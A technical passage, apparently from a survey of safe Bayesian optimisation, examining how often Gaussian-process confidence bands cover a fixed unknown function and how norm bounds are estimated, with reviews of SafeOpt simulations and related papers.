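The benchmark with x₂² shows that a nominal 95% band can cover one fixed function poorly. Statisticians have calculated large-sample coverage, over repeated noisy data, for several kinds of fixed function. The evidence for samples as small as those in a robot experiment comes from simulations.

### The best prior for estimating f

The large-sample theory begins with the error of the estimate. Van der Vaart and van Zanten conclude that a prior performs well when its regularity matches that of the unknown function. Kanagawa and colleagues give the exact result for Matérn kernels. Suppose prior samples have smoothness α, f has smoothness β, both exceed d/2, and there are n readings at random inputs. The mean squared distance between f and a function drawn from the posterior is then at most of order

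n^(−2 min(α, β)/(2α + d)).

The bound shrinks fastest when α = β, so the best prior is one whose samples are as smooth as f. The functions in that prior's RKHS are d/2 orders smoother than f. The table shows the effect of other choices for one parameter and β = 2.

| Smoothness α of the samples | Order of the RKHS | Exponent of n | Factor by which 100 times more data reduces the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
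| 1 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −0.75 | 32 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.80 | 40 |
| 4 | 4.5 | −0.44 | 8 |

Choosing the kernel so that its RKHS functions are as smooth as f, as in the second row, does little harm. A prior that is much too smooth does far more harm than one that is too rough.

This supports choosing a kernel by looking at its samples, but it doesn't yet establish anything about safety. Even if the error goes to zero quickly, the band can shrink faster and leave f outside.

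### Bias and spread

For a fixed f and fixed inputs, the error of the posterior mean at x has two parts. The noise makes the estimate vary from one data set to the next, with some standard deviation s(x). The regression also pulls the estimate towards zero and smooths it, which produces a bias b(x) that is the same in every data set. If λ equals the noise variance, the posterior variance is

σₜ(x)² = s(x)² + (average of b(x)² over the prior).

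The Bayesian band is therefore wider than the noise alone requires, because it also allows for the bias of a typical prior sample. Coverage for a particular f depends on whether its bias is smaller or larger than that of a typical sample.

For example, with a prior variance of 1 and a single reading y at x with noise variance 1, the posterior mean at x is y/2 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. For a fixed f, the noise gives the posterior mean a standard deviation of 0.5, and its bias is −f(x)/2.

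| True value f(x) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 11.0% |

If f(x) is drawn from the prior, the interval's average coverage is exactly 95%. For a machine with a fixed f(x), the coverage can differ from 95%, and when f(x) = 3 the interval misses f(x) more often than it contains it.

### Priors rougher or smoother than f

Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017) calculated the bias and spread for Matérn-type kernels on an interval, with random inputs that cover the whole interval, in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*. The RKHS has Sobolev order α, so ordinary prior samples have smoothness α − 1/2. However, Yang and colleagues shrink the prior variance as n grows, which makes the prior suit somewhat smoother functions and moves the dividing line to α.

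If f is smoother than α, the bias becomes negligible compared with the spread. The ratio σₜ²/s² tends to 2α/(2α − 1), which is 4/3 for α = 2. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 × √(4/3) = 2.26 noise standard deviations on either side, and its coverage tends to 97.6%, compared with about 97% for α = 3. A prior that is rougher than necessary therefore makes the interval slightly too wide, and the only drawback for the engineer is slower exploration.

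If the smoothness of f is below α, the bias can outgrow the spread, and for some functions coverage tends to zero. If the smoothness equals α, coverage can approach any value between 0 and 1, depending on the function.

The same pattern holds for bands that must contain f on the whole interval. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues used one function of smoothness just under 0.7, noise with standard deviation 0.1, and 1,000 data sets for each setting. With 200 readings, the nominal 90% band contained f in 99.3% of data sets for a Matérn kernel with ν = 0.1 and in 93.9% for ν = 0.15. With ν = 1.2, the band never contained f, with either 200 or 2,000 readings. The usual defaults of ν = 3/2 and 5/2 assume even smoother functions than ν = 1.2 does.

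For an ordinary prior, whose variance doesn't change with n, the same comparison of bias and spread gives a dividing line at α − 1/2, the smoothness of the prior samples. Functions in the RKHS are smoother than that, and for any one of them b(x)/σₜ(x) goes to zero as the inputs fill the domain. The Bayesian interval at each input therefore eventually covers the function's value with at least its nominal probability. This is one reason to use Bayesian intervals for fixed functions.

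But the number of readings this takes depends on the function. After any number of readings, the largest bias among functions of norm B is B √(σₜ² − s²), which is about Bσₜ/2 for α = 2. With B = 10, the value of the function with this bias is five posterior standard deviations from the average estimate, and the 95% interval contains that value in 0.02% of data sets. No number of readings makes the interval reliable for every function in the ball at once.

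### When the data choose the lengthscale

In practice the lengthscale often comes from the data. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, studied this for a prior close to the squared-exponential one. They work with an idealised model in which one observes every coefficient of f in an orthonormal basis,

Yᵢ = fᵢ + Zᵢ/√n,

where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians and n plays the role of the sample size. Under the prior, fᵢ has variance exp(−i/a)/a. A larger a makes the samples rougher, like a shorter lengthscale, and the value of a is the one that makes the data most likely.

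The main result concerns self-similar functions, whose coefficients fᵢ shrink at a steady rate, so that i^(1+2β) fᵢ² stays between two positive constants for every i. Many functions with a fixed finite smoothness behave roughly like this. For all self-similar functions, the coverage of the Bayesian credible set tends to zero. This set is a ball around the posterior mean, with distance measured by the average squared difference. Multiplying its radius by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) doesn't help.

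A rough calculation shows where this factor comes from. The posterior mean keeps about the first m = a log(n/a) coefficients and sets the rest close to zero. The squared spread is about m/n, because the prior variances of the neglected coefficients shrink exponentially and add almost no uncertainty. The squared bias is the sum of the neglected fᵢ², which is of order m^(−2β). Choosing m near n^(1/(1+2β)) would balance the two, but the fitted a is smaller than this requires and makes the bias larger than the spread by a factor of order √(log n). This factor grows slowly, from 2.6 for n = 1,000 to 3.7 for a million, but coverage fails once the bias dominates.

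Holding a fixed doesn't prevent this in the long run. With a = 5 and fᵢ² = i⁻³, the spread is about 0.16 and the bias 0.03 at n = 1,000, so the set is wide enough. At n = 100 million, the spread is about 0.0009 and the bias 0.008, so it is too narrow. A prior that is too smooth can seem adequate with little data and become overconfident as data accumulate.

For analytic functions, whose coefficients shrink exponentially as they do under the prior, enlarging the radius by a suitable constant factor makes coverage tend to one. But Karvonen and Oates point out that the functions engineers model are rarely analytic.

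Hadji and Szábo offer two ways to restore coverage. The first enlarges the radius by a multiple of log n and works for a broad class of functions that includes the self-similar ones. The second multiplies the fitted a by log n, which makes the prior rougher, and enlarges the radius only by a constant. It gives narrower sets than the first, but it has been proved to work only for self-similar functions.

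They also tested the repairs in ordinary regression with the squared-exponential kernel, random inputs on [0, 1] and noise variance 0.5, using 100 data sets for each sample size. The true function f has a cusp at its maximum, near x = 0.32. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval contained f(x) when each data set had 1,000 readings.

| Method | x = 0.25 | Maximum | x = 0.75 | Average width |
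|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted lengthscale | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Scaling parameter multiplied by log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

Hadji and Szábo prefer the last method because the widened intervals are so conservative. For safety, coverage at the maximum matters more than narrower intervals, and the last method still fails to cover the function there half the time.

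Smoothing makes the estimate too low at a sharp peak, but the dangerous feature in a safety function is a dip. Changing the sign of f and of the readings also changes the sign of the estimate and its intervals, so the intervals would miss a sharp dip as often as a sharp peak, and the estimate there would be too high.

### The distance to safe exploration

These theorems describe a much easier problem than a safe search because their inputs don't depend on earlier readings and cover the whole domain. A safe search meets neither condition. At the edge of the safe set, the bias comes from extrapolation, and more readings inside the set may do little to reduce it. The result that bias becomes negligible for every RKHS function doesn't apply there.

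Even the smallest simulations above use 100 or 200 readings, while a search on a robot may have 20. The theorems cover one data set at a time, but a safe search relies on its band in every round. Many guarantees for safe exploration assume a fixed kernel, whereas Hadji and Szábo fit theirs.

The negative results are therefore more informative for an engineer than the positive ones. If the bands from a prior that is too smooth miss f even with plentiful data from the whole domain, an engineer has little reason to trust that prior with a few readings from one corner. Good coverage under the easier conditions is weaker evidence of good coverage under the harder ones.

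### Violation counts for functions from an RKHS

Simulations can use realistic sample sizes. In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions of RKHS norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 50 random inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.5. They counted a violation if the function left the Gaussian-process band at any of 1,000 grid points. They believed this was the first experiment of its kind.

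The bands use a frequentist multiplier with the correct norm bound B = 2. For the squared-exponential kernel, this multiplier averages 4.20 for δ = 0.1 and 4.88 for δ = 0.0001. A Bayesian multiplier for one data set on the same grid would be 4.3 for δ = 0.1, so at δ = 0.1 the experiment tests a Bayesian band almost as directly as the frequentist one.

When the regression used the same kernel as the functions, with lengthscale 0.2, there were no violations in 500,000 data sets, while the guarantee for δ = 0.1 would have allowed 50,000. The Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 gave the same result. Fiedler and colleagues then lowered the multiplier in steps to 2. The Matérn bands still held, but with the squared-exponential kernel the bands failed for the worst function in far more than 1% of data sets.

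Next, they generated functions with lengthscale 0.2 and ran the regression with lengthscale 0.5. For some of the 50 functions, the failure rate now exceeded δ.

| δ | Average multiplier | Functions with a failure rate above δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

The count rises down the table because the standard becomes stricter, not because the bands get worse. For δ = 0.0001, two failures in 10,000 data sets exceed the allowed rate. The two functions in the first row are more worrying, because each failed in over 1,000 data sets. The multipliers are also smaller than with the correct lengthscale, because a longer lengthscale implies that there is less to learn about f. The formula therefore gives a smaller multiplier just when the band should be wider.

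The noise term in the 2021 formula lacks a factor of 1/√λ that Fiedler and colleagues include when they restate the result in 2024. The simulations use λ = 0.5, so the corrected noise term is at least 41% larger. Some of the violations might disappear with the corrected band, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that, because the functions need not lie in the RKHS of the kernel with the longer lengthscale.

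The opposite mistake, using lengthscale 0.2 in the regression for functions with lengthscale 0.5, produced no violations. As noted for unknown lengthscales, a shorter lengthscale can raise the norm, here by a factor of up to √(0.5/0.2) ≈ 1.58, so B has to rise too. Fiedler and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the bound holds without change in this case.

They also derive a band that allows for a wrong kernel. It contained every function in every data set, but its average width was about 95, whereas a function of norm 2 stays between −2 and 2.

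### Two recipes for a test function

Fiedler and colleagues found the violations with the wrong lengthscale only for functions they built from an orthonormal basis. When they built functions as sums of kernels, with the same norm and the same two lengthscales, no function violated the bands at a rate above δ.

For a kernel sum, they picked 5 to 200 random centres, gave each term k(·, xᵢ) a random Gaussian weight, and rescaled the sum to norm 2. For the second kind of function, they picked 5 to 50 of the first 50 squared-exponential basis functions ψⱼ at random, and again used Gaussian weights and rescaled the sum. Functions of the second kind seemed to turn more sharply.

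The covariances of the two kinds of function explain part of this difference. In the basis recipe, each of the 50 squared coefficients averages 4/50. On this domain the later basis functions contribute almost nothing, so the test functions have practically the same covariance as prior samples, scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.28. In the kernel-sum recipe, averaging over the centres gives a covariance roughly proportional to

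∫ k(x, z) k(z, x′) dz,

which is a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale √2 times as long. Kernel sums therefore resemble samples from a smoother prior. They are also taller, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 in the middle of the domain, because slow variation uses up less of the norm.

These averages don't fully explain the failures, which occur in a minority of the functions. Another likely reason is that some draws use only a few basis functions. Each ψⱼ with large j consists of two bumps near ±0.2√j, each about 0.14 wide. A function made of five of them can be almost flat in the middle and swing sharply near the ends of the interval, where a regression with lengthscale 0.5 smooths the swings away. About 13% of basis draws use ten or fewer functions, whereas 3% of kernel sums use ten or fewer centres.

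The method for generating test functions acts as a prior, even in a test described as frequentist. This is unavoidable because an infinite-dimensional norm ball has no uniform distribution to sample from. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a bound can look very conservative for the functions a method tends to generate and still be sharp for others in the same ball.

### From band violations to unsafe trials

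The 2024 experiment generated its 100 functions of norm 10 with the basis recipe, using lengthscale 0.14. These functions left a band with multiplier 2 in 27% of data sets on average. Each data set had 100 readings with noise variance 0.01. According to the published description, the inputs lie between 0 and 1 but the check covers the interval from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the domain has no data.

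This rate doesn't show that fixed functions leave the band more often than prior samples do. A multiplier of 2 gives about 95% probability at a single input, but the unobserved part of the domain is 21 lengthscales long. Counting level crossings suggests that more than half of prior samples would leave such a band somewhere. The experiment shows that a multiplier of 2 is too small for a guarantee over a whole domain, whether the unknown function is treated as a prior sample or as fixed.

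Fiedler and colleagues also tested how often such a band leads to unsafe trials. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, with new noise and a random safe start each time. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average and gave SafeOpt a correct Lipschitz constant. When the multiplier was 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. When they used the theorem's multiplier for δ = 0.01, 1,338 runs did so with a norm bound of 2.5, and none did with the correct bound of 10.

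Their summary of runs on all 100 functions puts these numbers in context.

| SafeOpt setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Theorem, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Theorem, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Theorem, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |

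The worst of the 100 functions has 2,862 unsafe runs, about seven times the average. If the recipe describes a factory's machines, the multiplier 2 meets a Bayesian target of at most 5% unsafe runs on average across them. It clearly fails a frequentist target of at most 5% for every machine.

The table also shows that with the correct bound, B = 10, SafeOpt could not start exploring in 30% of runs, and doubling B more than doubled that share. Final performance, which measures how far the function value at the apparent best safe input is above the threshold, relative to the true maximum, fell by about six percentage points. LoSBO, which relies on the Lipschitz constant for safety, had no unsafe runs and a final performance of 90.9%.

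A correct norm bound isn't enough if the lengthscale is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues ran a further test with Matérn kernels in which the regression used four times the true lengthscale, and they report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function, which is inconsistent because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the overall rate. Both figures are far above the permitted 1%. For ν = 3/2, quadrupling the lengthscale can multiply a function's norm by up to 8, so the supplied bound of 10, which was correct for the original kernel, may be far too small for the kernel used in the regression.

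### What a count of zero means for one machine

If one function has zero violations in 10,000 data sets, its failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The evidence about other functions is much weaker. If 50 independently drawn functions all pass, up to 5.8% of functions from the same recipe could still fail, at the same confidence level. The test puts no limit on failures among functions that the recipe practically never produces.

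A high failure rate on a single function is more conclusive, because it refutes the claim that a multiplier is safe for every function in the ball. The rate doesn't predict how often a real machine will fail, since that machine's f may differ greatly from the test function.

The engineer can't measure coverage on the real machine without knowing f. A simulator allows a more relevant test. The engineer can vary the masses, friction and delays within plausible limits, treat each resulting safety function as the truth, and run the whole search on it many times. This way of generating functions is still a prior, but it consists of physical assumptions that other engineers can check. Reporting coverage for the worst function as well as the average shows how much the result depends on the particular machine.

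## Models that combine the two readings

Besides testing a safety band, randomly generated functions can help choose the norm bound B. Tokmak and colleagues' variant of SafeOpt generates functions in the RKHS that agree with the measurements so far, and sets B to one of the larger norms among them. The engineer then doesn't have to guess B, but this brings a probability distribution over functions into a frequentist method.

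### Estimating B from random functions

In each round, the algorithm generates m = 1,000 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each a kernel sum with 500 centres. The first t centres are the inputs measured so far. The other centres are drawn uniformly from the interval, and their weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The algorithm then chooses the weights at the measured inputs so that the function matches the readings up to noise. Because each function is a finite kernel sum, its norm has a closed form.

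The algorithm sorts the 1,000 norms, discards the r largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as Bₜ. The theorem behind this step comes down to counting. Let q be the norm that a random function exceeds with probability γ. The number of norms above q then has a binomial distribution with mean mγ, and Bₜ falls below q only if at most r norms exceed q. The algorithm picks the largest r for which this has probability at most κ. For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, r is about 78, because one expects 100 norms above q and finds 78 or fewer with a probability just under 1%. (A neural network can raise Bₜ further, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.)

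The key assumption is that, given the readings, the norm of the true function f comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, ‖f‖ ≤ Bₜ with probability at least 1 − γ whenever Bₜ is at least q. Under the safety theorem, with confidence at least 1 − κ, all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). κ accounts for the randomness in the computer-generated functions, γ for the draw of f, and δ for the measurement noise. The experiments use γ = 0.1 and δ = κ = 0.01, so even when the computer-generated functions are representative, the theorem allows an unsafe trial in almost 11% of searches.

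The proof that this holds for all rounds together has a gap. It keeps the smallest Bₜ found so far, but each round's new readings and random functions may set Bₜ too low, and the minimum preserves any such error. The proof also bounds the failure probability in one fixed round, then applies that bound to the first round in which a failure happens, which is random. For a search of 50 rounds, one could close the gap by dividing γ and κ equally among the rounds. This would take about 4,300 random functions per round, with none discarded.

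### The recipe as a prior

In the frequentist setting f is fixed, and nobody can sample from whatever process produced it. Tokmak and colleagues impose a prior on f by generating random functions, and they concede that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They add that a fixed bound B also imposes prior knowledge, which is true, but the bound doesn't specify how likely the functions that satisfy it are.

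How much the prior matters depends on how many readings there are. If the readings are exact, the squared norm of a random function ρ splits into two parts,

‖ρ‖² = ‖μₜ‖² + ‖g‖²,

where g is what remains of the randomly centred terms after removing everything that the measured inputs determine. Only ‖μₜ‖² depends on the measured values. The mean of ‖g‖² is the number of random centres, times 1/3 for the random weights, times the average of σₜ(x)² over the domain. In most of the experiments the kernel is a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and lengthscale 0.1. After one reading in the middle of the interval, the mean of ‖g‖² is then about 142, which corresponds to a norm of about 12. Weights between −2 and 2 would double that norm. In the early rounds, when a mistake is most likely, B therefore comes mainly from two numbers that the engineer has to choose without knowing f. As the measured inputs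 become dense, σₜ shrinks and Bₜ approaches ‖μₜ‖.

In the main test of the norm estimate, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for only two of them, well within the permitted 10%. But these test functions were not generated in the same way as the random functions, and all their norms lie below the typical starting value of 12. A function of norm 30 would have a larger norm than practically every random function in the first round.

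A norm of 12 would make the search very slow, so the full algorithm also works on small cubes around the readings. Restricting f to a smaller domain cannot increase its norm. The recipe also uses fewer centres on these cubes, for example 50 on an interval of width 0.1. After one reading at the interval's midpoint, the mean of ‖g‖² there is about 2.5, which corresponds to a norm of about 1.6. The safety result covers each cube separately, but the algorithm relies on many at once. With three cubes around each of 30 readings, there are 91 domains, including the full one.

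In the experiments, the new algorithm safely found the optimum of a function of norm 5. SafeOpt with B = 25 did not find it in the available rounds, and SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe trials. The new algorithm also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks, where it adjusted a trained controller after a change in the physics, such as added wind for a lunar lander. In the tasks with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small B, because its grid had only eight or five points per parameter. The new algorithm's finer grids inside the cubes therefore explain part of its advantage there. On a real inverted pendulum, all 30 of its trials were safe.

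*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, assumes that ‖f‖ is at most the average norm of all possible random functions. This suits a fixed f better, because for a given machine the assumption is either true or false, and if it is true, the only probability in the norm bound comes from the computer's random draws. The disadvantage is that the bound must include a margin for error in estimating the average, and this margin is proportional to the range of possible norms. Under the later recipe a norm can in principle reach 500, so with 1,000 random functions and a failure probability of 1%, the margin alone would be about 26.

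### A prior sample in a larger space

One can also derive the norm bound B from an ordinary Gaussian-process prior. A prior sample has infinite norm in the kernel's own RKHS, but the zero-one law shows that its norm in a larger RKHS can be finite. This finite norm varies from sample to sample, so one sets B to a high quantile of it and applies a frequentist theorem in the larger space.

For the periodic Sobolev kernel of order s, Kanagawa and colleagues show that the powers θ between 1/(2s) and 1 − 1/(2s) give suitable spaces. With s = 2 and θ = 1/2, the larger space is the RKHS of the order-1 kernel. The squared norm of a prior sample F in this space is

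Σᵢ Zᵢ² √ρᵢ = Z₁² + Σⱼ j⁻² (Z₂ⱼ² + Z₂ⱼ₊₁²),

with a mean of about 4.29. It is at most 9.2 for 95% of samples, so the engineer can set B = √9.2 ≈ 3.03 and use the order-1 kernel for the regression.

The result is more informative than an ordinary Bayesian guarantee, which limits only the average failure rate. For at least 95% of the functions drawn from the prior, the probability of failure over the noise is at most δ. In a factory with 1,000 machines and δ = 0.05, about 950 machines would each fail in at most 5% of their runs, and the other 50 would have no guarantee. The new guarantee also depends less on the prior, which is used only to choose a value for B. If the prior is wrong, the band still covers every f whose norm in the larger space is at most 3.03.

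This makes the band much wider. Suppose there are ten exact measurements, equally spaced around the circle. Halfway between two neighbouring measurements, the posterior standard deviation is 0.130 with the order-2 kernel and 0.99 with the order-1 kernel. A Bayesian band for 1,000 inputs, with a multiplier of 4.5, has a half-width of 0.59. The band from the larger space has a half-width of 3.0, only slightly less than the 3.5 of the prior's 95% interval before any measurement.

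A power closer to the upper limit of 3/4 works better. With θ = 0.7, the band uses a kernel of order 1.4, whose posterior standard deviation at the same input is 0.42. The norm bound rises to 4.2, but the half-width falls to 1.8. The approach cannot be used for priors whose samples lie in no RKHS, such as a Matérn prior with ν = 5/2 over six parameters.

### A smoother prior

The engineer can instead keep the band's kernel and choose a prior whose samples lie in that kernel's RKHS. If the band uses the order-2 periodic kernel, a prior of order 3 is smooth enough. The norms of its samples have the same distribution as in the previous example, because the ratio of the eigenvalues is again j⁻². The 95% quantile is therefore still 3.03, and the probability is still over both the draw of f and the noise.

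The table compares the half-widths for the ten exact measurements.

| Prior for f | Approach | Kernel in the band | Multiplier | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | Bayesian, 1,000 inputs | Order 2 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Order 2 | Larger space, θ = 0.5 | Order 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Order 2 | Larger space, θ = 0.7 | Order 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Order 3 | Bayesian, 1,000 inputs | Order 3 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
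| Order 3 | Smoother prior | Order 2 | 3.0 | 0.40 |

The half-width of 0.40 relies on a smoother f than the one in the first row, which makes it look better by comparison. Under the same order-3 prior, the Bayesian band is more than four times narrower.

For Matérn kernels, the extra smoothness can be a strong assumption. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that samples from a Matérn prior lie in the RKHS of another Matérn kernel if the prior's ν exceeds the other kernel's ν by more than d/2. If f has six parameters and the band uses ν = 3/2, the prior needs ν above 4.5, so its samples have at least four continuous derivatives. That is hard to justify for a machine with friction or contact. The guarantee can still hold if f is rougher than the prior implies, because f may still have a norm below B.

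The random functions of Tokmak and colleagues nearly fit this construction. Like the test functions built from kernel sums, they resemble samples from a smoother prior. The eigenvalues of that prior's covariance are proportional to ρᵢ², so the mean squared norm in the RKHS of k is proportional to Σᵢ ρᵢ, which is finite. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and one parameter, kernel sums of this kind are about as smooth as samples from a Matérn prior with ν = 7/2. An engineer who uses this recipe therefore assumes that f is much smoother than the kernel's name suggests.

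### Finitely many features

The conflict between prior samples and RKHS functions disappears if one keeps only the first M basis functions, or features, of the infinite series. The radius of the RKHS ball that contains 95% of samples then grows like √M, as it does on a grid.

For the order-2 periodic prior, 39 features keep the remainder's standard deviation below 0.01, and the 95% radius is then 7.4. In the example with ten measurements, this radius gives a half-width of 0.96, and the discarded frequencies add roughly 0.1. The resulting band is narrower than either band from a larger space but wider than the Bayesian band, whose half-width is 0.59. The failure probability has to account for samples outside the ball, samples with an unusually large remainder, and the noise.

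Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, use a finite set of sines and cosines mainly to save computing time. With N readings, adding one more takes on the order of N² operations in ordinary Gaussian-process regression but only M² with M features. Their theorem is entirely frequentist, with a norm bound B in the infinite-dimensional RKHS, so the probability is over the noise only. If Pg is the part of the unknown function g that the features can represent, the band is

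|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |g(x) − Pg(x)| + β σ(x),

where μ and σ come from the regression with M features. The multiplier β contains B, the usual noise term and a term for the effect of the discarded part on the readings. If the discarded part is never larger than ε, that last term is at most ε√N divided by the assumed noise level. This is the misspecification term from the analysis of a function just outside the RKHS, except that ε now has a formula. For weights that imitate the squared-exponential kernel, ε is at most 2B times the square root of the sum of the discarded weights.

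The extra width can be negligible. Jagdt and colleagues applied the band to a simulated inverted pendulum, with B = 20, a noise level of 0.0005 for one state variable and enough features to keep ε below 0.000005. With 400 readings, the extra term adds at most 0.2 to a multiplier above 20. In their tests, the controller explored about as well as one using the full Gaussian process.

The trigonometric features add their own assumption, because they generate only periodic functions. In the pendulum experiment, the period for the angle is 1.2 times the width of the domain, or 3 radians. The functions in this RKHS are also analytic, so one that matched the pendulum's dynamics on the domain would match them everywhere. But the dynamics contain the sine of the angle, which repeats every 6.28 radians. The true model error therefore lies outside the space for every B, even with the linear kernel that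 Jagdt and colleagues add. They argue that the effect is negligible if the period is long enough. That may well be true, but a complete guarantee would need a term for the approximation error.

### Prior samples that cover a fixed function

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the two readings in the opposite way. It treats the unknown function f, the dynamics of a system such as a pendulum or a car, as fixed, with a known bound B on the norm of its difference from a prior model. The algorithm nevertheless draws M functions from the Gaussian-process prior and accepts a control policy only if the policy is safe under all of them.

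The proof needs a lower bound on the probability that a prior sample stays close to f. Taking the prior model as zero for simplicity, if F is a prior sample and ‖f‖ ≤ B, then

P( |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ζ for all x ) ≥ exp(−B²/2) P( |F(x)| ≤ ζ for all x ).

With enough independent samples, at least one is therefore within ζ of f with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody knows which one, so the policy has to be safe under all of them. A safety margin proportional to ζ and to the square of the episode length covers the difference between the close sample and f. As data arrive, the algorithm clips the samples to the current confidence band. While f is in the band, clipping cannot move the close sample further from f.

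The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the computer's draws and the noise, for every f in the ball. Tokmak and colleagues instead need f to behave like one of their random functions. Here the prior is used to generate candidates, and these samples only have to come close to f.

The drawback is the number of samples the theorem requires. For the order-2 periodic kernel with one state variable, B = 2, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a rough calculation gives at least 4.7 million. Raising B to 5 multiplies this number by about 36,000, and with several state variables the exponent grows in proportion to their number. The paper notes that the bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the theorem no longer applies to a fixed f when the number of samples is below the bound.

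In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the algorithm satisfied its safety constraint in every training episode, while a version that checked only the posterior mean violated it. The method also kept the cost within its limit on a real remote-controlled race car, but that experiment used a set of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the proof does not cover it. Safety here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit, so a single run can exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem.

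### Estimating the norm without a prior

The methods above that derive B from a distribution over functions require the user to justify that distribution. Wenzel and colleagues instead assume that f is somewhat smoother than a general member of the RKHS. The norm of the interpolant μₙ rises towards ‖f‖ as exact measurements fill the domain. The extra smoothness makes the gap between the two norms shrink like a power of the spacing h between inputs, which approximation theorists call superconvergence. One can then compute ‖μₙ‖² for several spacings, fit the curve c − c′hᵇ to these values, and take c as the estimate of ‖f‖².

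In the earlier example of x² with the Brownian-motion kernel, ‖μₙ‖² is 4/3 − 1/(3n²), which has exactly this form with h = 1/n. The values for n = 5, 10 and 20 are therefore enough to recover the true squared norm, 4/3.

Wenzel and colleagues give a second algorithm, which estimates an upper bound on the norm by summing a geometric series. For sin(2πx) and one of their Matérn kernels, the true norm is 21.192. The fitted curve gives 21.190, and the second algorithm gives 21.288. The fitted curve is accurate on all the test functions with known norms, but some of its estimates are a little too low, so they shouldn't serve as B without a margin.

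The convergence theory is exact, but Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because they apply a limiting result to finitely many points. The approach provides no failure probability, and a narrow dip between grid points could make the estimate far too low. The tests use up to 513 points for one parameter and 6,561 for two, so the approach can't yet handle problems with many parameters.

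The measurements also have to be noise-free and safe to take at every grid point. A search on a real machine cannot meet these requirements, because the grid would include the unsafe settings that the search is meant to avoid. The method is better suited to functions that a computer can evaluate at will, such as a chemical reactor controller that is too slow to run in real time. Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of this controller's control law as 46.0 and replaced the controller with an interpolant through 50 points. They checked the resulting error bound on a 100 × 100 grid, and it held at every point.
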